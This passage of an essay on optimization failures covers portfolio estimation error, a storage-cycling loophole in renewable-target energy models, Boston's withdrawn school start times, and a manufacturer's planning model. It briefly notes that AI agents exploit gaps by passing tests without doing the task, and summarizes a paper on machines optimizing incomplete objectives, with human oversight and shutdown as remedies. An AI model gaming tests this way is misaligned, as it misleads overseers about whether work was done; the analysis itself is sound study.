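When S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, which are similar to the values for the US stock market, 25 assets require 3,086 months, or 257 years, and 50 assets require twice as long. Estimating the covariances as well adds comparatively little. These figures depend heavily on how far equal weighting is from the optimum. When S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, 25 assets require only 208 months, but in one simulated market where S and E were almost equal, they required 29,227 months.

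### The case for optimizing anyway

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the fault lies in the forecasts, not the optimizer, because averages over short rolling windows often imply returns that no sensible person would expect. According to a reader's summary, titled *In Defense of Optimisation*, the study used 13 datasets, some going back to 1926, and three simple assumptions about returns: the same return for every asset, an estimated risk premium for each, or an average over all past data. The optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights.

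This agrees with DeMiguel and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. Assuming the same return for every asset amounts to minimizing variance, which was also among the better approaches in DeMiguel and colleagues' study. The main disagreement is over long samples. DeMiguel and colleagues tried a window that kept growing and found only a slight improvement, and by their formula even 80 years of data would be too little for 25 US stock portfolios. Kritzman and colleagues probably benefited more from plausible return assumptions than from long samples.

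In a short 2025 article, the same three authors restated their case and wrote that a preference for equal weights implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless. That goes too far. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed the equal split as a benchmark and said explicitly that they weren't recommending it. Their result could also arise if estimates contain useful information but their errors do more harm than the information does good.

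*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from Markowitz's method, and gain more as they consider more assets. Every additional asset adds error in the formula above, but it also gives a skilled forecaster another chance to use that skill.

Kritzman had earlier called "error maximization" hype, and Michaud (2019) disputed this in a published comment. The two-asset example gives each of them some support. If the investor can't sell short, the mistaken 9% leads the optimizer to put everything in the first asset. The return is still 8% and the standard deviation rises from 19.95% to 20%, so the mistake does almost no harm. It does serious harm only when the optimizer can take very large positions.

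### Wrong constraints that help

A ban on short sales can rule out the true best portfolio. This is likely when a single factor, such as the overall market, drives most returns. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) showed in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* that such a ban can still reduce risk.

Suppose an investor wants to minimize the variance of a portfolio of two assets, which have standard deviations of 20% and 30% and an estimated correlation of 0.9. The calculated optimum is 164% in the first asset and −64% in the second. Without short sales, it is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

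| True correlation | Standard deviation with short sales | Standard deviation with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 26.2% | 20% |

The ban adds 2.4 points of risk if the estimate is correct, but removes 6.2 points if the true correlation is 0.6. Jagannathan and Ma proved that a ban has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated covariances and then optimizing without the ban. In the example, the ban is equivalent to lowering the covariance from 0.054 to 0.040. It affects assets with high estimated covariances, and high estimates are more likely than low ones to be overestimates, as with the estimated value of the chosen option in the optimizer's curse.

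A ban on short sales is thus a form of shrinkage that needs no explicit prior, but it hurts performance when the data are good. In simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, constraints improved Markowitz's method when it had only short samples but made it worse when it had 6,000 months of data.

*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that a portfolio chosen by robust optimization converges to equal weights as uncertainty about the distribution of returns grows without limit. It also notes that errors in expected returns are roughly ten times as damaging as comparable errors in variances, which helps explain why methods that ignore expected returns do relatively well.

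### Tests since 2024

Gelmini and Uberti replicated the 2009 comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024) and found that equal weighting was still hard to beat. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) found much the same for two US stock indexes. Among the Nasdaq 100 stocks, equal weighting had the highest annual Sharpe ratio of all the methods tested, at 1.156, while the portfolios designed to maximize that ratio had some of the lowest.

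For the Dow Jones stocks, the minimum-variance portfolio had a lower standard deviation than the equal-weight portfolio, as intended (13.0% against 16.3%). But it also earned less, 10.1% a year against 17.2%, so its Sharpe ratio was lower, 0.774 against 1.049. An investor who cares mainly about avoiding large swings might still prefer it.

*Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) reports better results for optimization in a system where AI agents first select the stocks. Of 15 combinations of method and objective, 11 beat equal weights over six months and 10 over about two and a half years. The evidence is fairly weak, because the featured portfolio's advantage over an equally weighted S&P 500 had a p-value of 0.067. The comparison also used the best-performing models, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. If 15 methods were equally good and their results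 independent, the best would look, on average, 1.7 standard deviations better than it was.

Some AI investment systems now build in shrinkage. *MemTrial* (2026) describes language-model portfolio agents that learn from a memory of past decisions. The system shrinks each agent's portfolio toward a conservative reference portfolio. It also tests on new data whether the values it assigned to past experiences correlate with what those experiences contributed.

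## Electricity storage models: a loophole in a renewable energy target

Markowitz's method goes wrong because of errors in its input numbers. Some models produce bad plans even when every number is right, because a constraint allows something nobody foresaw. This has happened in models that researchers and governments use to plan electricity systems.

In 2020, 137 countries had renewable energy targets for electricity. A German law of 2021 aimed for renewables to supply 65% of gross electricity consumption by 2030. Modelers add such a target to a cost-minimizing model as a constraint. The solver then computes how many wind turbines, solar panels, power plants and storage units to build, and how to run them in each hour of a year. *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2022) showed that these models can meet the target partly by wasting electricity.

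### Two megawatt-hours that nobody uses

When wind and solar plants could supply more power than people need, the sensible response is to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. Kittel and Schill consider such an hour, with a demand of 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Without storage, renewables generate 100 MWh, and the rest of their potential output is curtailed.

Now suppose the solver charges a storage unit with 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh from it in the same hour. The unit returns 80% of the energy it takes in, so it ends the hour as full as it began. Consumers receive 92 MWh directly from renewables and 8 MWh from storage. Renewable generation is now 102 MWh, and the extra 2 MWh count toward the target even though the storage unit lost them.

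The model could also have gained those 2 MWh by building more turbines, but that costs more than running existing equipment. Kittel and Schill call the result unintended storage cycling. It is a fault in models and doesn't describe how anyone runs real storage.

### Three versions of the target

Whether cycling pays depends on how the constraint treats storage losses. Let R be the year's renewable generation, F its fossil generation, D demand, L the energy lost in storage, and φ the target share. The target can require renewables to cover none of the losses, a proportionate part of them, or all of them:

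```
none              R ≥ φ·D
proportionate     R ≥ φ·D + φ·L
all               R ≥ φ·D + L
```

Storage has to end the year as full as it began, so generation equals demand plus losses: R + F = D + L. Replacing R with D + L − F turns each version into a limit on fossil power:

```
none              F ≤ (1 − φ)·D + L
proportionate     F ≤ (1 − φ)·D + (1 − φ)·L
all               F ≤ (1 − φ)·D
```

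If renewables need not cover any storage losses, each megawatt-hour lost allows one more megawatt-hour of coal or gas generation. If they must cover losses in proportion to a target of 80%, each megawatt-hour lost allows a fifth of a megawatt-hour more. If they must cover all losses, L drops out of the limit on coal and gas generation, so wasting electricity does not raise that limit.

In Kittel and Schill's model, each megawatt-hour that goes into or out of storage costs €0.50, so the cycle in the example costs €9.

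| Losses that renewables must cover | Credit from wasting 2 MWh, at an 80% target | Cost per MWh of credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 MWh | €4.50 |
| Proportionate part | 0.4 MWh | €22.50 |
| All | 0 | No credit at any cost |

In hours with surplus power and spare storage capacity, the solver cycles the storage whenever the target's shadow price per MWh is above the figure in the last column.

Proportionate coverage is the closest of the three to what governments write into law. The German target is based on gross electricity consumption, which includes storage losses, so a modeler who translates the law faithfully also copies the loophole. Unlike the nurse roster, where the mathematics misstated the rule, the fault here is in the rule itself, which was adequate only as long as nobody searched for the cheapest way to satisfy its wording. AI agents exploit the same kind of gap when they pass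 a test without doing the task.

### Results at a target of 80%

Kittel and Schill tested the three versions in a simplified model of the German power sector with annual demand of 520 million MWh. The solver could build solar panels, wind turbines, coal plants, gas turbines, and storage resembling pumped hydro. They also tried other ways of stating the target, such as a share of generation instead of demand or a maximum share for fossil power, for a total of 12 formulations. Cycling appeared in all eight formulations that left some losses uncovered and in none of the four that covered them all.

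The plans with cycling were cheaper in the model. They had slightly more solar capacity but less wind, the most expensive renewable source modeled, and coal plants made up for the missing wind power. Carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher with no coverage of losses than with full coverage, and 6% higher with proportionate coverage.

Proportionate coverage led to the most cycling, though it had a less harmful effect on emissions. Each wasted megawatt-hour earns only a fifth as much credit, so the solver has to waste more of them to get the same relief.

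Some of the extra emissions come from a weaker target rather than from cycling. L also includes the ordinary losses of useful storage, which raise the limit on fossil power too, so the versions with incomplete coverage are weaker targets even without cycling. The supplement to the preprint, *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2021), separates the two effects. A 77% target with full coverage yields the same renewable share as an 80% target with no coverage, if both are measured against demand. The 77% target lets fossil plants supply 23% of demand instead of 20%, which is 15% more. The weaker target therefore probably accounts for somewhat more than half of the 25%. The supplement likewise attributes slightly more of the extra coal power to the weaker target than to cycling.

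The problem also grows with the target. Below a renewable share of 40%, the model builds no storage, so no cycling occurs. Above that, cycling increases faster than the share. At 100%, proportionate and full coverage become the same constraint, and wasting energy brings no gain under either, but a model with no coverage still cycles storage and burns some fossil fuel.

### Finding the fault

Cycling is visible in the hourly results, where the same storage unit charges and discharges at once. It is easy to miss in the annual totals, because renewables reach 80%, every hour's demand is met, and the cost looks plausible. An analyst can measure the cycling in each hour as the smaller of the energy charged and the charging needed to replace what was discharged. In the example both are 10 MWh, so all of the charging was cycling.

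Kittel and Schill found no earlier description of the problem in the energy modeling literature, although many modelers had seen it. Developers and users confirmed that it had occurred in 15 of 21 European models for planning power sectors or whole energy systems. These include the commercial model PLEXOS, the open-source model PyPSA, and DIETER, from which Kittel and Schill derived their own model. They couldn't establish whether anyone had seen the problem in the other six, and they don't claim that published studies using the affected models are wrong.

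Robust optimization would not have fixed the problem, because it varies only the numbers in a model, and here the constraint itself is wrong. Suppose the modeler allows the storage efficiency to lie between 75% and 85%. Charging 10 MWh then wastes at least 1.5 MWh. To guarantee 2 MWh of credit, the solver would charge 13.3 MWh instead of 10, so the robust plan cycles the storage more. The guaranteed credit falls to zero only if the range includes an efficiency of 100%, which no real storage achieves.

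### Rewriting the constraint

Kittel and Schill recommend full coverage, although it makes the target slightly stricter than the policy. A model with an 80% target ends up about one percentage point above 80% by the usual proportionate measure. A modeler who needs exactly 80% can lower the target, to 79.3% in Kittel and Schill's example, but has to find that figure by trial and error, and it changes with the data. For most purposes the overshoot seems acceptable, especially as governments are raising their targets anyway.

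They also consider changing what the target measures. If it counts the power that renewables could have generated without curtailment, wasting surplus power through storage losses doesn't help meet the target. But actual renewable generation may then be much lower than the target suggests. Requiring a fixed amount of wind and solar capacity has the same weakness.

Replacing a renewable target with a cap or price on carbon emissions removes the reward for extra renewable generation, and with it the incentive to cycle storage, provided that using storage costs something. But a carbon cap is a different policy. It favors gas over coal, for instance, while a renewable target treats them alike, so a model with a carbon cap can't be used to estimate what a government's renewable target will cost.

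Modelers could instead raise the running cost of storage until cycling no longer pays. Kittel and Schill advise against this because the cost would have to be well above that of any current technology, and the model would then build too little storage for useful purposes.

Even full coverage can fail if something else in the model rewards waste. When Kittel and Schill made curtailment very expensive, the model with full coverage also began to cycle, because losing surplus power in storage was cheaper than curtailing it.

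The repaired constraint may still allow other ways to lose energy. In a model with several regions, the solver can send power back and forth to lose some of it in the lines. In one with electric cars, it can cycle power through their batteries, and in one with heat storage, it can hold heat longer than necessary so that more leaks away. Kittel and Schill suggest adding each such loss to the constraint. This resembles Dantzig's caps on bouillon and bran, because the solver can still exploit any loss the modeler forgets.

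Full coverage can be written more simply as F ≤ (1 − φ)·D, which has no loss terms. If demand is fixed and a single target applies to the whole system, wasting energy in storage, power lines or anywhere else doesn't help meet this limit, so the modeler doesn't need a complete list of losses.

At least one planning model, GenX, lets users choose whether its renewable and carbon dioxide constraints account for energy lost in storage. Its *model configuration* documentation page lists the switch.

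### Forbidding simultaneous charging and discharging

A more direct remedy is to ban simultaneous charging and discharging. The modeler gives each storage unit a yes-or-no variable for every hour that determines which of the two it can do. This is physically accurate for a single battery, but a large plant with several independent modules can charge some while discharging others.

The ban makes the problem nonconvex. If a battery can charge or discharge at up to 10 megawatts, the ban allows a plan that charges at 10 and a plan that discharges at 10, but excludes the plan halfway between them, which does both at 5 megawatts at the same time. A model of one year also needs 8,760 of these variables for each unit, and the solver can take much longer. *Robust Design of Multi-Energy Systems Accounting for Mixed-Integer Operational Problems* (2026) adds that this nonconvexity may lead to designs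 that are not robust.

The ban also doesn't close the loophole. If two consecutive hours each have a demand of 100 MWh and surplus wind, the solver can charge 10 MWh in the first hour and discharge 8 MWh in the second. Renewables then generate 110 MWh and 92 MWh, or 202 MWh in total, and the model again gains 2 MWh of credit. The usual check misses this because no hour has both charging and discharging. In Kittel and Schill's tests without the ban, cycling across hours made up only 4% of the total. They expect a ban to shift much of the rest into this form, which is harder to detect, but they didn't test it.

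The ban on simultaneous charging and discharging still matters when a plan depends on storage doing both at once, which the equipment can't do. *Tight MIP Formulations for Optimal Operation and Investment of Storage Including Reserves* (2024) cites a transmission planning study whose optimal investments were unworkable for this reason.

Much of the later research is about enforcing the ban with fewer yes-or-no variables. One approach is to identify conditions under which a linear model never needs to have storage charge and discharge at once. *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation of the Energy Storage* (2025) points out that some earlier conditions are very restrictive, because real storage has losses and electricity prices can be negative. If the market pays €20 for each megawatt-hour consumed, a battery that charges 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh in the model earns €40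 for wasting 2 MWh.

Morales (2025), in *The Polyhedral Structure of Energy Storage Operations*, tested 2,000 battery scheduling problems based on Danish market prices, including negative ones. In the best earlier linear model, the battery charged and discharged simultaneously in 43% to 77% of cases. Morales derived additional linear constraints that exclude no workable schedule, and adding them eliminated this behavior in all 2,000 problems. The tests covered one battery at a time, but the constraints can also be added to larger models that need to stay linear.

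In *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Exact Relaxation of Energy Storage*, Liu, Li and Guo (2026) proved that simultaneous charging and discharging by a single storage unit makes the linear model's optimal value wrong only if it is profitable and the unit has spare power capacity. Otherwise, an analyst can remove it from the schedule afterward without changing the optimal value. They therefore solve the linear model first and add yes-or-no variables only for periods in which simultaneous charging and discharging would be profitable. In their five-period example, the linear model gave a profit of $35.59. Adding a yes-or-no variable for one period lowered the profit to $30.49, the correct optimum.

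These methods make schedules physically possible, but they don't change what counts toward a renewable target. A solver can still waste power by charging storage in one hour and discharging it in another if doing so helps meet the target.

### Cycling when nothing is gained

Cycling can also occur in models without a renewable target. *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) models a German system with only wind, solar and hydrogen storage, and sets all running costs to zero. Curtailing surplus power and losing it in storage then cost the same, so an optimal solution can include either. Cycling occurred in about 5,200 hours of the year at an average location.

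Cycling brings no benefit in this case, so a small cost is enough to discourage it. Adding €1 per MWh to the cost of either storage or renewable generation removed nearly all of the cycling and left the optimal investments unchanged. Kittel's earlier advice against raising storage costs still holds for models with a target, because cycling brings a real gain there that the added cost would have to outweigh.

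The necessary cost depends on the solver's settings. Solvers stop when a solution is close enough to optimal, so they can overlook very small costs. With loose settings, Parzen and colleagues needed €100 per MWh to eliminate cycling, which is unrealistic and distorts the plan. With their default settings they needed €10, and with strict ones €1. (They tried only powers of ten, so the true thresholds may lie in between.)

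Another proposed remedy is to solve the model twice, first for the lowest cost and then for the least waste among plans with that cost. This would break ties without inventing any costs, but it was proposed without being tested. It wouldn't help when a renewable target doesn't cover losses, because only wasteful plans then reach the lowest cost.

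## Boston's school start times: an objective that left out what families valued

The storage models went wrong because a constraint rewarded wasting electricity, but a plan can also fail because its objective omits something people care about. In December 2017 the Boston public schools announced new start times, chosen with the help of an optimization model, and withdrew them about two weeks later.

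The district's work with optimization began with its buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes a national competition that the district launched in the winter of 2016. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was Dimitris Bertsimas (co-inventor of the budgeted uncertainty set), Arthur Delarue, and Sebastien Martin. Their algorithm assigns students to stops, combines stops into routes, and assigns buses to routes. It cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, and the district kept using it.

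### New times for 105 schools

Start times affect the cost of buses because one bus can serve several schools if they start far enough apart. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at the same time, the district needs 30, but if it spreads their start times across the morning, ten can serve all three. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a method that estimates a bus cost for each pair of schools, based on both start times, and lets a district weigh the total cost against other goals.

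Boston's other goals included later start times for teenagers, who research suggests learn better when school starts later, and having more elementary students finish before 4 p.m. The plan would have raised the share of students in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8:00 or later from 27% to 94%, according to the Associated Press (2017). But the buses had to make several trips each morning. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to limit transportation costs.

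WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would have changed their start times, and that some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15. Jamaica Plain News named three schools in one neighborhood that would have started at least two hours earlier.

Another goal was racial equity. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017) reports figures that superintendent Tommy Chang gave parents. Only 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black students and 27% of Latino students. Under the plan, just under half of the elementary students in each group would have started that early. The plan would have closed the gap by giving more children in every group an early start. A measure of equality alone can't distinguish this plan from one that closes the gap by giving fewer children an early start.

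### The withdrawal

Hundreds of parents came to a school committee meeting in mid-December. One of them said, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," according to press reports collected by the parents' group QUEST. Earlier dismissal would have meant that parents had to pay for more after-school care or work less. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, one father said a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. The Boston branch of the NAACP objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of color, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*.

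On December 22 Chang withdrew the plan, which he said had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". None of the goals in these reports concerned how far a school's start time would move. If an objective gives no weight to this, a schedule that moves a school's start time by two hours to save one bus scores higher than one that keeps the start time unchanged.

Chang had argued that no meaningful reform could avoid affecting most schools. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that some schools had to move by two hours. A penalty for large moves would have let the district see how much more bus money a less disruptive schedule would require, or how many more teenagers would have to start early.

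Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive that people find it "hard to see the big picture" when a change hurts their own children. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, presents the whole project as a blueprint for public policy. The evidence for this is good for the bus routes, which the district used, but much weaker for the start times, because no school ever opened on the new schedule. Parents may well have given too little weight to other people's children, but after-school care was a real cost that the district's transportation budget did not include.

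### Hitch's criterion problem

Economists at the RAND Corporation had described this difficulty in the 1950s. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, called it the criterion problem. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) described the choice of criteria as the central problem of operations research and complained that analysts usually chose them casually.

*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) elaborates Hitch's argument. Nobody can optimize a whole company or government at once, so each department optimizes its own part, which Hitch and McKean call sub-optimization. A department can then do better by its own measure while the organization does worse. One of McKean's examples is a sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose it can spend $5,000 to sell $100,000 of goods or $30,000 to sell $300,000, and the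 company earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before selling expenses. The smaller campaign has the better ratio, 20 to 1 against 10 to 1, but after selling expenses it earns $25,000 and the larger one earns $60,000.

McKean also warns about costs that fall on someone else. A delivery department may choose the cheapest way to deliver its own parts and raise other departments' costs. He compares this to a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbors' laundry bills. Similarly, a Boston school schedule that needs fewer buses saves the district money, but some of that saving may come from families who must pay for more after-school care.

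Hitch's 1956 paper comments on a lecture by a Professor Koopman and borrows an example from it. A navy judges its convoy escorts by the probability that they keep submarines from getting through the screen of warships. Hitch objected that the best plan by this test is probably to keep all the ships in the harbor. If the analyst adds a constraint against that, the best plan becomes to form a few very dense screens, which may not let enough cargo cross the Atlantic. Hitch advised analysts to beware of criteria that must be "repeatedly hedged by constraints". By that standard, Dantzig's caps on bouillon and bran were a sign that fullness was a poor objective for a diet.

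His remedy was to choose a lower-level criterion that is consistent with the higher-level aim. This is easier for some problems than for others. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, wrote that the air force could study separately whether to extend its bombers' range with larger aircraft or with refueling in the air. It could not do the same for the choice between overseas and domestic bases, because foreign bases had political consequences far beyond bombing. Boston's two projects differ in a similar way. Once the start times are fixed, better bus routes have fairly limited effects outside the transportation department, whereas start times affect the working day of every parent with a young child.

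### A bomber for one strike

RAND had also made a serious mistake of this kind. CSBA's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a history by the defense analyst Barry Watts, describes a study of strategic bombers that Edwin Paxson's team finished in March 1950. The team looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single initial strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed budget and a fixed amount of nuclear material. It compared about 400,000 combinations and recommended cheap turboprop bombers over jets.

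The study measured damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost, although popular accounts sometimes say that it ignored the lives of aircrews. The per-aircrew measure favored a heavier plane, of 170,000 pounds instead of 107,000, but still a turboprop.

More seriously, the study left out the value of surviving bombers. Staff at the Air University, the air force's college for officers, pointed out that these planes could fly second and third missions, and that counting those missions would probably favor jets. They also argued that jets would be more efficient if budgets were larger. The air force, which was already buying jets, rejected the study's advice. Three months after the study appeared, the Korean War began, and the defense budget more than tripled.

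Watts concludes that the air force was right, citing the B-52, a jet bomber that entered service in 1955 and is still flying. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since Paxson's team could not have known about the war in Korea, although the team could have known that some bombers would return.

The same mistake can occur in the layout of an air base. Wohlstetter's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) notes that the air force had asked contractors to place buildings close together to save on roads and plumbing. A compact base is cheaper but easier to destroy with one bomb.

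### Leaving out one of three services

Hitch complained in 1956 that analysts had no body of theory for choosing criteria. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply a small part of one. They study a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective mentions only some of them:

```
real value      U(s1, ..., sL)        rises with every attribute
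resources       C(s1, ..., sL) ≤ 0    C also rises with every attribute
floors          si ≥ bi               for each attribute i
objective       V(s1, ..., sJ)        rises with each of its attributes; J < L
```

The machine moves through feasible states, and its objective eventually gets as close as possible to the highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

Suppose a town spends $12 million a year on roads, schools and parks. The value of each service is the base-2 logarithm of its budget in millions, so doubling a budget adds one point. The real score is the sum of all three values, but the objective includes only roads and schools.

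| Roads, schools, parks ($ million) | Score in the objective | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.75, 5.75, 0.5 | 5.05 | 4.05 |
| 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 5.15 | 1.15 |

At first, moving money out of parks improves both scores. After the equal split, the real score falls while the objective keeps rising. Each further halving of the parks budget subtracts a full point for parks and adds less and less for the other two services, but the solver keeps cutting because any gain in those two raises the objective.

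An optimal plan funds parks at their floor. If a plan gave parks more than that, moving a little of the money to roads would raise the objective, so the plan would not be optimal.

The town can still gain when one attribute falls to its floor. If a law guarantees parks at least $2 million, the town's score rises from 5 to 5.64 points, but with a floor of $1 million or less, it ends below 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit, meaning that for any real score u, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute makes the final score fall to u or below. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when, for every u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.

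The town meets this condition. No service can get more than $12 million, so none can be worth more than about 3.6 points. A plan worth at least 5 points in total therefore can't have a parks value below about −2.2. Among the affordable plans worth at least 5 points, the highest objective score is about 4.90. Taking slightly more from parks pushes the objective above 4.90, and every affordable plan that scores above 4.90 is worth less than 5 points. The same argument works for any other value of u.

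The condition fails if a dollar is worth the same wherever the town spends it. Moving money from parks to roads then loses no value, so an incomplete objective does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that the loss comes from diminishing returns, or from attributes that take more resources to increase as their levels rise. Most things that people value probably have one of these properties.

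### Holding still or changing the objective

One remedy in the paper is to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain. In the town, parks would keep their $8 million, and roads and schools would share the other $4 million. The town already splits that money between them in the best way, so the solver would change nothing. The remedy prevents the loss, but also the improvement from 5 points to 6. It is also hard to apply, because the designer must protect a long list of attributes without knowing everything that belongs on it.

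The other remedy is to let the person update the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently add the most real value per unit of resources. In the town these are roads and schools at first, since an extra dollar there is worth four times as much as a dollar for parks. When the money is split equally, an extra dollar is worth the same for all three, and the person stops the machine. This works only if the machine moves slowly enough for the person to react and does not waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

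Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. At each step the objective includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resources, and the machine holds everything else fixed. In the town, the machine would first split the $10 million for roads and parks equally between them, then do the same with the money for schools and one of the other two, and repeated steps would bring all three toward $4 million. The person still has to know how much an extra unit of every attribute is worth, including those that the objective leaves out. In Boston, the district seems to have learned how much families valued the omitted attributes only when parents objected.

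### How well the theorem fits Boston

Boston resembles the town in that buses are a limited resource and the reported goals left out something families valued. But the theorem doesn't fit Boston exactly. In the theorem's model, the solver can always improve its objective by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute. In Boston, twenty schools kept their old times, and moving a school that already has a suitable time improves nothing. Start times can also move by only a few hours, which limits the possible loss.

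The theorem assumes a single person with a single measure of value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining many people's preferences to later work. That problem was central in Boston, where teenagers would have gained sleep while families with young children would have lost money and time. Nobody measured whether the gains would have outweighed the losses, so the episode can't show that the plan would have made the city worse off overall.

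The district dropped the new schedule altogether, which is the crudest form of interaction in the paper. This protected families from the two-hour shifts in start times, but most students in grades 7 to 12 still started before 8:00. The racial gap in early starts also remained, and Chang said the old times still contained "institutional inequities".

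## A manufacturer's production plan: review by planners

At one large manufacturer, the people who had to carry out an optimized plan could object while an analyst was still building the model, whereas Boston's parents first saw the new school schedule after the district had announced it. DeJans (2026) describes the manufacturer's project in *The Fifth Column*. He worked on it as an employee of the company, which he doesn't name.

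The manufacturer had factories on several continents and hundreds of suppliers. Dozens of planners each kept a spreadsheet for their part of the business, and a coordinator took weeks to reconcile the spreadsheets by hand. DeJans's first prototype solved in a minute or two. It maximized profit margin, so its plans swung production from month to month toward whichever programs had the higher margin. Factories can't change their output that fast, and suppliers count on steady orders. Planners had always smoothed production by hand, but they thought of this as common sense, and the objective left it out.

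### Three commitments that could not all hold

In one meeting, a planner said that a plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. A second planner said that no program could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a third said that the plant could make at most 1,000 units. If x is the output of the product and T is the plant's total output, these commitments are:

```
x ≥ 600
x ≤ 0.4·T
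T ≤ 1,000
```

The last two limit x to 400, so no plan meets all three, and the solver reported that the model was infeasible. In the spreadsheet process, someone would have quietly adjusted a forecast.

In a model with thousands of constraints, that message is little help without a list of the constraints that conflict. Commercial solvers can therefore search for an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of constraints that can't all hold but becomes feasible if the modeler removes any one. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991). A simple way to find such a subset is to remove the constraints one at a time, putting each one back only if the rest become feasible without it. The constraints left at the end form the subset.

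DeJans's solver returned exactly the three commitments above. The company could lower the minimum to 400, raise the share to 60%, or expand the plant to 1,500 units, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one of these. The planner who needed 600 units eventually said that some customers might accept delivery a month later. DeJans believes this was easier to concede because the conflict came from a solver's output and not from a colleague.

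### Why contradictions are easier to find than omissions

A solver can detect infeasibility without any knowledge of the factory. If T is at most 1,000, then 0.4·T is at most 400, and the three constraints imply that 600 ≤ 400. Every infeasible linear program has a proof like this, in which some combination of its constraints adds up to a false inequality.

A model that is feasible but wrong contains no such contradiction. If the planner with the 40% rule had missed the meeting, the solver could have scheduled 600 units and labeled the plan optimal. The monthly swings were this kind of error.

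### A price for breaking a commitment

DeJans's next step was to let the solver break the constraints that planners insisted on protecting, at a price. If a plan breaks a constraint by an amount s, the objective loses p·s, where people choose the penalty p. Operations researchers call this an elastic constraint. With the capacity limit left firm, the conflict becomes:

```
maximize     profit − p1·s1 − p2·s2
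subject to   x ≥ 600 − s1
             x ≤ 0.4·T + s2
             T ≤ 1,000
             s1, s2 ≥ 0
```

At full capacity, s1 and s2 must add up to at least 200. Suppose every product earns the same margin, each unit short of the minimum costs $50, and each unit over the 40% cap costs $80. The solver then plans 400 units, which breaks only the minimum. If the shortfall penalty is $100 instead, it plans 600 units, which breaks only the cap. It doesn't plan 500 in either case because the penalties per unit are constant, so the same violation costs less for every unit. To get a plan between 400 and 600, a per-unit penalty has to rise with the size of the violation. If the first 100 missing units cost $50 each and the rest cost $120 each, the solver plans 500 units.

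A penalty also limits how much the model will give up to obey a constraint. In the Wyndor model, an extra hour in Plant 3 is worth $100. With a penalty of $120 an hour, the solver stays within the plant's 18 hours, but at $80 it uses six hours of overtime to make two more doors.

Brown and Rosenthal recommend using penalties very widely and write that "There is no such thing as an infinitely valuable constraint." This is more convincing for promises and policies than for physical limits. If Plant 3 physically can't run for more than 18 hours, a penalty for exceeding that limit lets the solver return an impossible plan.

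Calculating what each constraint cost helped the manufacturer find obsolete ones. A procurement manager learned that a minimum purchase negotiated three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in each planning cycle, and removed it that afternoon. But these figures leave out any benefit that the model doesn't include. Dantzig's cap on bouillon cubes also worsened his model's result, since it reduced the fullness of his diet. Some of the manufacturer's purchase minimums existed because a planner had lived through a supplier crisis. A high cost is a good reason to ask why a constraint exists, but it doesn't show that the company can do without it.

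### Profit first, stability second

To stop the monthly swings, DeJans's team ranked two objectives. The solver first finds the highest possible profit, P*. It then looks for the steadiest plan among those that earn almost as much. Let x(i,t) be the output of program i in month t, and let τ be the share of profit that the company is willing to give up:

```
minimize     the sum of u(i,t) over all programs and months
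subject to   profit ≥ (1 − τ)·P*
             −u(i,t) ≤ x(i,t) − x(i,t−1) ≤ u(i,t)
             all the original constraints
```

Each u is at least the size of one month's change, up or down, so minimizing their sum minimizes the total change.

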